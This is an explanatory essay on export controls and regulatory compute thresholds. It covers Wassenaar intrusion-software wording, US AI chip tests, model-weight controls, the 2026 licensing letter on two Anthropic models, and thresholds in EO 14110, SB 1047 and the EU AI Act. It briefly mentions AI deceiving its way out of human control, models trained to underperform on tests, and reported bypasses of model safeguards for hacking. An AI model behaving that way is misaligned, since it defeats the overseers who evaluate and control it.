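The government renegotiated the Wassenaar Arrangement's text with the other members in 2016 and 2017 instead of amending its own draft. The members narrowed the text in two steps. The Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017), published that February, lists the new wording for the hardware and software entries that the members had agreed on in December 2016. The *Summary of Changes* of December 2017 adds the exclusions. Neither lists any change to the definition of intrusion software.

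| | 2013 | After the 2016 and 2017 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and software for | "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software | "generation, command and control, or delivery" of intrusion software |
| Technology for developing it | No exclusion for defensive work | Excludes "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" |
| Software updates | No exclusion | Excludes basic updates that the system's owner or administrator authorises |

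In the security industry, "command and control" means an attacker directing infected machines remotely. A laboratory that runs a virus to study it operates intrusion software but does not command anyone's infected computer, so the change took some defensive work out of the entry. It did not help penetration testers much, because they also send commands to the machines they have broken into. Unlike spies, testers have the owner's permission, but this is hard to tell from the code.

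The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the American rule that adopted the new text, therefore added conditions about people and purposes. It created an exception that lets companies send these items to most countries without a licence. The exception does not cover embargoed countries. With some exemptions, it also excludes government buyers in a list of countries and private buyers in a shorter list. Nor does it apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item against a computer system without the owner's authorisation. The bureau expected the rule to add only 170 licence applications a year.

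The rule drew 12 comments, compared with almost 300 for the draft. Some researchers still thought the exclusions were too narrow, because they also share information about attacks for study or prevention, even when there is no particular flaw to fix. In May 2022 the bureau replied that much of what they described had never needed a licence, and it promised guidance rather than new text. It also attached the same condition about unauthorised use to the encryption exception, because an exporter could otherwise have added encryption to a hacking tool and shipped it under that looser exception.

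The American control took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the United States had agreed to it. The 2013 wording was too broad from the day the members adopted it, because it covered penetration testing, and anybody who did that work could have pointed this out. The 40-bit limit fitted its purpose fairly well in 1992 but became useless as computers got faster. Outsiders could follow that decline by timing attacks, and raising the number was at least an obvious next step. Changing a number could not fix "operation" or "communication", and the negotiators had to find out what defenders do before they could exclude it. But once a functional phrase is right, it has little reason to become outdated. The definition of intrusion software does not depend on how fast computers are, and it needed no amendment in either round.

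The members could repair the text in 2016 and 2017 only because all of them agreed, including Russia. Agreement has since become harder. The European Commission (2025) attributed the small number of list changes in 2024 to Russia's behaviour after its invasion of Ukraine. According to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), EU member states accept commitments among themselves, and the Commission adds the items to the EU list without waiting for consensus. The EU made the first of these additions, which included quantum computers, in 2025 and extended them in November 2026.

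## AI chips and AI models in export law since 2022

AI chips multiply large tables of 16-bit or 8-bit numbers quickly, but the export control on fast computers does not count arithmetic on numbers that short. The US government therefore needed a different measure when it set out in 2022 to keep these chips from China's armed forces and intelligence services.

US export controls on AI chips began in August 2022, when the government told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, in a private letter that it would need a licence to sell its A100 and its forthcoming H100 to China. Export law allows the Bureau of Industry and Security to send a company such a letter, which lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, to require a licence for particular sales even if no entry on the control list does. These letters often come before public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related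 to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, and in this case a public rule followed in October.

### Scoring a chip

The October 2022 rule created ECCN 3A090, an entry for advanced chips. To fall under it, a chip needed a processing score of at least 4,800 and the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The bureau later named the score Total Processing Performance (TPP). The formula, which also appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), is

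TPP = 2 × M × L

where M is the number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and L is the word length in bits. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts that as two operations, which explains the 2. The exporter adds up the scores of all the processing units on the chip and has to use the highest speed that the manufacturer claims. If the chip works at several word lengths, the highest score counts.

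Nvidia's published speeds for the A100 give these scores:

| Word length | Operations a second (trillions) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 9.7 | 621 |
| 32 bits | 19.5 | 624 |
| 16 bits | 312 | 4,992 |
| 8 bits | 624 | 4,992 |

The A100 has a TPP of 4,992, which is 4 per cent above the threshold. It scores the same at 16 and 8 bits because it does twice as many 8-bit operations and the formula gives each one half the weight. Under Adjusted Peak Performance, the measure for computers, the chip scores at most 8.7 weighted teraflops, and the threshold for a whole computer is 70.

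The condition on data exchange reflected how developers train large models. They divide the work among thousands of chips, which must keep passing intermediate results to each other, so a chip with slow links is idle much of the time.

### Chips built to fit the rule

A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could sell chips to China without one by slowing the links between them. By November 2022 it was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with links that ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. In 2023 it added the H800, a version of the H100 with links that ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. Careful programming can partly make up for slow links, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, published in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

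In October 2023 the bureau replaced link speed in the test with performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area. Density addresses a different loophole, in which a manufacturer splits one chip into two. Half an A100 would have a TPP of 2,496, low enough to escape a test based on TPP alone. But it would also have half the area, so its density would still be 6.04, above the bureau's stricter density threshold of 5.92.

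| TPP | Density | Selling a data-centre chip to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Licence, unless the bureau clears the sale after 25 days' notice |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | The same |

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, scored 5,285, so the new rule covered it, much as the older rules had covered Apple's desktop computer. Nvidia released a Chinese edition that scored 4,707.

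Nvidia designed the H20 for data centres by disabling most of the arithmetic capacity of its large H100 chip. This lowered the TPP to 2,368, just under 2,400. Because the chip stayed the same size, its performance density also fell, to 2.9. These two values put the H20 outside the controlled ranges in the table above.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Density | Links (GB/s) | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
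|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Not covered | Not covered |

The H20 could do less than a sixth as much arithmetic per second as the H100, but it read from its memory faster, at 4 terabytes a second compared with about 3.4. Memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a finished model. The 2022 and 2023 tests measured arithmetic, which matters most in training, and did not include memory speed. As developers used more of their chips to run models, the H20 became more valuable to its Chinese buyers, but its TPP stayed the same.

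### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed an export licence, along with any other chip that matched its memory speed or link speed. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the published thresholds, and the government restricted it without amending them. In July Nvidia said that the government had promised to grant licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

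President Trump went much further in December 2025 and agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a 25 per cent cut. The H200 has faster memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic performance, so its total processing performance (TPP) is more than three times the 2022 threshold.

A rule of January 2026 left the definition in 3A090 unchanged, so the H200 still needs a licence, but it changed how the bureau reviewed applications for China. The bureau would now consider them one by one, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Sellers also had to meet conditions, such as independent testing in the United States and a limit on the share of their output that went to China. The rule added memory speed to the criteria, and its thresholds were just high enough to include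 the H200 and one chip from Nvidia's rival AMD.

The government collected its 25 per cent through a tariff on chips that entered the country for testing. The tariff order also defined the chips it covered by TPP and memory speed, in bands so narrow that one of them (a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, memory between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second) effectively described the H200. Bands this narrow in effect name particular chips, so they are as certain as a list but go out of date as soon as the manufacturer releases a different chip.

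*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. On 16 November the department issued an interim rule on another gap that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres outside China. A definition of a chip could not close that gap, because the chips never entered China.

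Congress may now write part of the policy into statute. Lau and colleagues report that, at the start of December 2026, lawmakers were circulating chip provisions for the annual defence bill. Congress used the same kind of law in 1997 to freeze the computer threshold at 2,000 MTOPS. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. The Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both supported adding chip restrictions, but the House and Senate had not agreed on a text.

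So far the executive has made these changes alone. The United States wrote 3A090 outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, so the bureau did not have to wait for other governments to agree. It rewrote the whole chip test a little over a year after adopting it, whereas the latest increase in the computer threshold, which changed a single number, took 15 months. Because the rules can change this quickly, a seller cannot rely on the published figures, as Nvidia learned with the H20.

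### Model weights on the control list

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Biden administration published in its last week, extended the chip licensing requirement worldwide. It measured countries' chip allowances in TPP. Most countries got a default allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, while 18 close partners faced few limits.

The same rule controlled AI models for the first time, under a new code, ECCN 4E091. It covered weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Sending the weights abroad in effect exports the model, because anyone with enough chips can then run it and more easily remove its safeguards. The Bureau of Industry and Security worried that a terrorist group with one stolen copy could keep the model's abilities permanently. It would therefore normally refuse licences for most of the world, but companies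 based in the 18 partner countries could receive weights without a licence if they met security conditions. The control also covered weights that foreign companies produced abroad with American chips.

The E in the code stands for technology, and software has its own letter, D. The bureau described AI models as "software programs" in its introduction to the rule but classed their weights as technology without explaining why.

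Classifying weights as technology matters most for foreign employees, because sharing controlled technology with them counts as an export even inside the United States. The same rule covers source code but not object code, the machine-readable form in which companies ship most programs. A laboratory in California would therefore need a licence to share weights with its Indian engineers, which it would not need if weights were object code. The bureau had to write an exemption for people who work for American companies or for companies based in the partner countries.

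Model weights fit neither "technology" nor "software" well. The statute defines technology as information necessary for the "development, production or use" of something else. Weights could count as technology because they are information needed to use a program, the code that runs the model. They could also count as most of the program, because the code does nothing meaningful without them. The first reading probably works better in law, since weights are a table of values and contain no instructions. But the drafters of the definition had in mind blueprints and manuals, which engineers can read to learn how something works, and no engineer can learn how a model works by reading its weights.

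### Counting to 10^26

The entry covered the weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations, a threshold first used in a 2023 executive order. The bureau called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures as they became available. Its argument for the threshold resembled the 1995 argument for the supercomputer threshold. Models below 10^26 were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so the bureau reasoned that controlling them would achieve nothing. Government experts expected models above the threshold to make dangerous activities much easier.

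The rule uses a very simple model to show how to count training operations. If the model has N weights, computing an answer for one training example takes 2N operations, and working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N, so training on D examples takes 6 × N × D operations. The same formula is a common rule of thumb for large language models, where each example is a word or part of a word. Training a model with a trillion weights would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion examples.

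Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total, but collecting and selecting the data did not. That would have left a loophole for distillation, because training the smaller model takes very few operations, so the bureau closed it with a rule on synthetic data. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data that a single other model had generated, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train that model too.

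If a company trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and then uses that model's private outputs to train a smaller one with 2×10^25, the larger model is below the threshold, but the smaller one counts as 1.1×10^26 or slightly more, so its weights need a licence. This is odd, because the smaller model is probably the weaker of the two. But without the clause that adds the larger model's compute, a company could have trained a close copy of a covered model with a hundredth of the compute and exported it without a licence.

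### A threshold that moves by itself

The control did not cover published weights. American export law has long exempted published information, and the bureau judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. It knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The exemption works like the one for printed books in the encryption cases. A company needed a licence to send its weights to a laboratory in Brazil, but it could post them online without one for anyone to download, including people in China.

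People often build on published models, so the bureau also exempted models derived from them, up to a limit on the additional training. The limit was 2.5×10^25 operations or 25 per cent of a certain reference number, whichever was higher. (The introduction to the rule gives 2×10^25, but the entry itself has 2.5.)

The control covered a closed model only if its training compute reached both a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations and a relative one, the reference number. The reference number was how many operations a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download.

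The clause added that the reference number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". Here is an invented sequence of events:

| Event | Operations needed to match the best published model | Threshold in effect |
|---|---|---|
| The rule begins | 4×10^25 | 10^26 |
| Someone publishes a much stronger model | 3×10^26 | 3×10^26 |
| Researchers publish better training methods | 10^26 by the new methods | 3×10^26 |
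| Someone publishes a still stronger model | 2×10^26 by the new methods | 3×10^26 |

In the second row, the threshold triples without any official action, and the limit on building from published models rises with it, from 2.5×10^25 to 7.5×10^25. The company that publishes the stronger model need not be American, so a Chinese developer could have narrowed an American export control by releasing its model's weights. The clause was meant to work this way. In the 1990s, presidents had to persuade Congress, in a separate report each time, that a computer was so widely available that controlling it was pointless. This clause would have made the same adjustment without a report.

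In the last row, the best published model has improved again, but better methods have reduced the computation needed to match it, so the threshold stays where it was. If open models improve mainly through efficiency, they can overtake closed models without moving the threshold at all. Some closed models would then still need a licence although anyone could download a better one. The clause could also exempt a model stronger than any published one, if a company with secret and very efficient methods trained it using only 2.5×10^26 operations. The bureau's introduction describes the exemption as covering models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the clause compares operations, which are not a reliable measure of power when models are trained with different methods.

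The reference number was also hard to determine because it depended on how many operations somebody would need to use, which nobody observes. *The Parting Blow*, an account by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes it as the number of operations used to train the best open model, which would be much easier to look up but could be far higher. A company could rely on guidance from the bureau, or on opinions from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, if any existed. Otherwise it could ask the bureau to classify its model. The institute got a new name and mission in June 2025.

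### The rescission that did not happen

Companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, under the new administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security published *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The department told its staff not to enforce the rule and said that a replacement would follow. Many accounts have since described the rule as rescinded, but the announcement was a press release, which cannot repeal a regulation.

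The department drafted a final rule and sent it to the White House office that reviews regulations on 26 February 2026. It withdrew the draft on 13 March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) and Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* reported. The rule may have kept some of the 2025 changes, because according to the government's regulatory agenda, the bureau "intends to rescind portions" of them.

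Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, about the press release. On 12 May 2026, GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement of non-enforcement was a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. GAO accepted the department's argument that the rescission was still only planned.

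The law firm Pillsbury noted for exporters that the 2025 rule, including 4E091, was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and legally in force, though the government was not enforcing it. The government has five years to bring a case, so a company that ignored the rule in 2025 was relying on a press release to protect it until 2030. The definition of a controlled model thus remained in law unchanged, but it had never governed a real export.

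### The letter to Anthropic

The Commerce Department next controlled AI models on 12 June 2026, using an is-informed letter instead of 4E091. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It required a licence to export two newly released models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any destination or any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

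According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had told officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards on Anthropic's models and use them for hacking, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other models shared them. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

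Lutnick claimed two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A section of the export regulations lets the bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence user. (Early commentary guessed at a different power, over weapons of mass destruction, because the letter was not yet public.)

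Commerce had to treat the model itself as an export, which it had not done before. The 2025 rule had controlled only model weights. Mayer Brown points out that, to count as "technology" under the regulations, something must be necessary for developing, producing or using another item, and that Lutnick did not name one. The regulations do list "models" as an example of technology, but the word has been there since at least 1996 and means something like an engineer's scale model.

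In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the Bureau of Industry and Security told companies that using software over a network is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A customer who types a question to Claude uses the model in this way, receiving an answer but not the weights. The 2025 rule deliberately left such access unrestricted so that foreign users could benefit from models whose weights were held securely. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power.

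This part of the directive is the hardest to justify under the existing text, but it was the only part that could have addressed the danger Lutnick described. That danger came from people using the models over the internet, and enforcing 4E091 would not have reduced it.

### Naming the models

The letter set no compute or capability threshold. Lutnick identified the models by name, and a follow-up letter called them the "Covered Models". Anthropic therefore knew which models it could not offer, but other developers had to guess what would subject their own models to similar restrictions. Rather than wait to find out, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to release its next models first to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials.

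A name is also a weak description of a model. Developers often retrain and update their models, and the complaint in this case concerned safeguards, which Anthropic could change without renaming the model. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could have taken a more general approach by using 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for items that the government wants to control before it has written a proper entry. The bureau could have published the technical features that worried it under that category, and other companies could have checked their models against them.

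Critics also objected to the order's breadth. The rule on military intelligence covers particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners everywhere, including users in Canada and Britain. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented step from controlling transfers of technology to controlling its mere use. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers. A letter sent to the department on 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), raised questions about what the new use of export powers meant for other developers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according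 to S&P Global (2026).

The government had some reason to act by letter. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the fear of foreign military use a factual basis. A letter takes effect at once, and if officials believed that attackers could gain access to these abilities, waiting months for a general rule made little sense. That argument supports an emergency order of a few weeks, but it gives less support to a worldwide ban on foreign users and none to leaving the reasons unpublished.

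### How the controls ended

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes, left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

On Tuesday 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reproduces his statement. Anthropic said the same day that Fable 5 would return worldwide on 1 July. Some accounts therefore give 30 June, when the legal control ended, and others give 1 July, when customers got the model back. The licence requirement had lasted 18 days.

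DW reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to actively look for security risks and cooperate with the government. It had already promised to work with officials on standards and releases for the two models. Neither model was on the control list before, during or after the episode, and after the withdrawal it remained unclear whether the department still thinks it can license a model or a conversation with one.

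## The first compute thresholds for AI models, 2023 and 2024

The threshold of 10^26 operations in the 2025 export rule goes back to a 2023 debate about how to define a frontier model. Researchers first tried to define one by what it might be able to do. That definition was of little use to a company planning a model, because nobody could predict what the model would be able to do.

### From dangerous abilities to a number

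*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Examples of these abilities included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception. The paper's 24 contributors came from universities and think tanks, and from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

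They chose the word "could" so that some duties, such as risk assessments, would apply before training. They also thought that no existing model had such abilities yet, so a definition limited to proven abilities would have covered no models. The definition left out narrow models, such as a program that designs toxic molecules, because their makers can foresee the harm and more specific laws can deal with it.

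Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a binding rule, and looked for a better one in an appendix. One option was for an expert agency to keep a list of dangerous abilities. But the agency might keep adding to the list until it burdened ordinary developers, and a company still couldn't tell from the list whether its planned model would have any of those abilities.

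The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" discussed options for defining frontier models in regulation but did not recommend any of them outright. One option was to treat any foundation model trained with more than a certain number of operations, such as 10^26, as potentially dangerous. This test is simple and objective, and developers can apply it before training because they plan their training runs carefully. The paper estimated that 10^26 operations would cost roughly $100 million, so a developer who could reach the threshold could also afford to comply.

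They also foresaw that models below the threshold would become more likely to be dangerous as better training methods got more ability out of the same compute. They suggested a formula that would lower the threshold automatically as new models did better on standard tests, much as some dollar amounts in American law rise with inflation. Officials and legislators in Washington, Brussels and Sacramento adopted compute thresholds, but not the formula.

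### Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" in terms close to those of Anderljung and colleagues. The model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Companies developing such models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

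A company could not easily tell from that definition whether it had to report. The order therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions and update them "as needed on a regular basis". In the interim, companies had to report models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if they used "primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA. The order also covered data centres that could perform 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. This was a speed threshold, like those in older export rules on computers, used alongside the new thresholds on total compute.

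By July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, although researchers estimated that one biological model had passed 10^23. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, doubted that compute was a good proxy in biology, where data quality matters more and few researchers had studied the effect of scale. The word "primarily" in the biological threshold was another weak point. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, cite an analysis showing that a developer could train a general model on every known protein sequence and avoid reporting it if most of the training data was of other kinds and total compute stayed below 10^26.

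In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to turn the reporting duty into a regular programme. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the interim thresholds were the only ones the order had.

### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler made the fullest case for compute thresholds. They argued that regulators need a first filter that is easy to apply and picks out a few models for closer examination, and that such a filter can be useful even if it measures danger poorly.

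Scaling laws, which are patterns that researchers found by training models of many sizes, link compute to ability. As developers use more compute, a model's loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are) falls along a fairly smooth curve, and a model with a lower loss usually does better on practical tasks. Loss is thus another imperfect link between compute and risk, and Heim and Koessler called compute "a very crude proxy". Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues more simply that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in the largest models first.

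Alternatives to compute thresholds were harder to use. Tests of a model's abilities cannot be run while a company is still planning the model, and researchers disagreed about which tests were adequate. A company could also choose easy tests or train a model to do badly on them. By contrast, a company that cut compute to stay below a threshold would normally get a weaker model. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that better training methods could let companies use less compute without weakening the model, but they regarded such methods as natural progress rather than evasion. That is a fair point about the companies' motives, but the threshold still misses the resulting model.

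Outsiders can check a model's training compute more easily than its abilities, because cloud companies already record how long customers use their chips. One Nvidia A100 running at full speed performs about 1.9×10^20 operations in a week. A training run of 10^25 operations would therefore take about 5,300 of these chips ten weeks, and a cloud company would very likely notice a customer that large.

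Heim and Koessler concluded that crossing a compute threshold should mainly trigger reporting and testing, and that the safeguards a company needs should depend on the test results. A developer of a large but harmless model would have to do some paperwork and testing, and could later drop any precautions that proved unnecessary. They compared this approach with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires extra risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

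The main early criticism was Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere and had been among the 24 contributors to the 2023 proposal, though contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it. Hooker concluded that compute thresholds as governments were using them were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and that people overestimated their ability to predict which abilities would appear at which scale. No model in use at the time met the criteria of the executive order, which suggested to Hooker that the order rested on a belief about future models rather than on any harm from existing ones. *The Limits of Thresholds*, by Cohere's policy staff, reaches a milder conclusion and recommends thresholds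 that change over time and clearer rules for counting operations.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misdescribed both the regulations and the purpose of thresholds. They were right that the rules mostly used compute as a filter, and a government that wants warning of new dangers has good reason to set its threshold just above the compute used to train existing models. Their reply is weaker on the pace of change. A filter stops working if models below the threshold become dangerous. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, but it weakened faster because developers soon found other ways to improve models.

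### California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in the California legislature in February 2024. An earlier version compared new models with those of 2024, but the version the legislature passed defined a covered model by two fixed conditions. Training had to use more than 10^26 operations, and that compute had to cost more than $100 million at the prices in effect when training began. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the compute thresholds, while the $100 million condition would have stayed in the statute.

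The cost condition protected small companies, but it would also have changed the definition over time. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in 2024, assuming a low rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 chip. At that price, a developer could buy 1.4×10^26 operations for $100 million. They also cited an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If that continued, $100 million would buy about 2.8×10^26 operations after two years and 5.3×10^26 after four. A fixed sum of money therefore acts as a compute threshold that rises without amendment, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had suggested lowering the threshold over time.

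Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by focusing on the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. California enacted a different frontier AI law, SB 53, a year later.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have regulated AI systems according to their use, with strict duties for a program that screens job applicants but not for a spam filter. Uuk (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the proposal made no provision for a model that could serve thousands of uses. Uuk's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, warned about this gap in August 2021. The EU's member states began to discuss it that November, a year before ChatGPT appeared.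 The European Parliament proposed separate rules for foundation models in June 2023, and negotiators settled the final version that December.

Article 3 of the Act builds up the regulated class through three definitions:

- A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products (point 63).
- High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models" (point 64).
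- Systemic risk is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that can spread widely and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society (point 65).

Providers, the companies that put models on the market, must write technical documentation and have a copyright policy for every general-purpose model. If a model has systemic risk, they must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

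One of the two ways a model can enter this stricter class under Article 51 is by having high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Pistillo and colleagues cite press reports suggesting that negotiators may have lowered the threshold from a figure above 10^26. The lower threshold covered models already on sale, including GPT-4 and, by outside estimates, Google's Gemini Ultra.

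The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must judge whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the first group, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, compute, the kinds of input and output, test results and autonomy. They also include the number of registered individual users and the model's impact on the market, which the Act presumes to be high once the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission could therefore designate a fairly small model because many businesses use it.

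Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. In the notification, it may argue that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model remains classified as having systemic risk. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

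### What the 2025 guidelines added

The rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. Two weeks earlier, the European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding but will guide enforcement, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

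The Commission offered a test for "significant generality" because companies cannot measure it. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model is general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* traces this approach to a recital, one of the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, which associates generality with at least a billion parameters. The guidelines allow exceptions, such as a model above the threshold that can only transcribe speech.

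Under another recital, the compute counted towards 10^25 includes everything used before deployment to improve the model's capabilities, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Heim and Koessler wanted to count pretraining alone, because the scaling laws described only pretraining. The two ways of counting gave similar totals in 2024, but the EU's broader wording has proved more durable because it still works if developers move much of their compute to later stages.

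Counting synthetic data also partly covers distillation. The recital does not mention the compute used to train the stronger model, which the American export rule of 2025 counted in some cases, so a developer could use a very large model to teach a smaller one and stay below 10^25. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that this might not work, because benchmarks can also show that a model has high-impact capabilities. The EU may leave another gap by counting only floating-point operations, whereas the executive order also counted operations on whole numbers.

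Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original took 3×10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. A company that becomes a provider this way has duties only for its own changes. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expected few existing modifications to qualify.

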